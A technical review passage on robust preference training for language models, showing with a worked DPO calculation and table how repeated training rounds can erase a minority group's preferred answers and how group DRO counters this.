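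Much of the research on robust preference training concerns a single round on a fixed dataset. *TPO* (2026) builds on group DRO for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, and cites Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) and Ramesh and colleagues (2024) for earlier uses of the max-min idea. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) instead protects against changes in the questions users ask. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) protects against noisy preferences, and argues that collecting more data is unlikely to resolve uncertainty about what people want. However, a method that mistakes a lasting disagreement between two groups for noise may not serve the smaller group.

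In repeated training, the model also determines which answers people compare. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a procedure in which the current model writes pairs of answers, annotators choose between them, and the developer trains the next model on that round's comparisons. An answer that the model has stopped giving no longer appears in the pairs, so annotators' preferences about it go unrecorded.

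A small calculation with DPO shows how this can happen. DPO compares the new model with a reference model. For a pair of answers, its loss is

−log σ(β × change in the log-odds of the preferred answer),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β controls how far the model may move. Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer formal answers, 20% always prefer plain ones, and β is 1. The average loss is lowest when σ equals 0.8 for the formal answer, which multiplies the odds of a formal answer by 4. If the developer uses the latest model as the reference in each round, the odds multiply by 4 every time.

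| Rounds completed | Plain answers | Pairs with one answer of each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 32% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 11% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.8% |

After one round, the share of plain answers matches the share of annotators who want them. Repeating the process causes the harm, even though no annotator leaves or changes their mind. By the fourth round, the minority can express its preference in fewer than one pair in a hundred.

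Group DRO gives the two groups equal loss, which requires no change in the odds, so the model keeps giving plain answers half the time. In this case a robust objective removes the cause of the loop by preventing the model from dropping the answers that the minority prefers. This works only if the developer knows which annotators belong to which group and the minority remains among them. If the developer switches to group DRO after four rounds of average-loss training and still uses the latest model as the reference, the share of plain answers stays at 0.4%. Using the original model as the reference instead would return it to 50%.

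It is hard to find a published experiment that follows a minority's preferences through several rounds of robust training. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closer than work on fixed datasets, because it also analyses training on lists of answers from the current model. However, its method is designed to be robust to errors in how annotators rank those answers, so it does not specifically protect a group whose preferences differ from the majority's.
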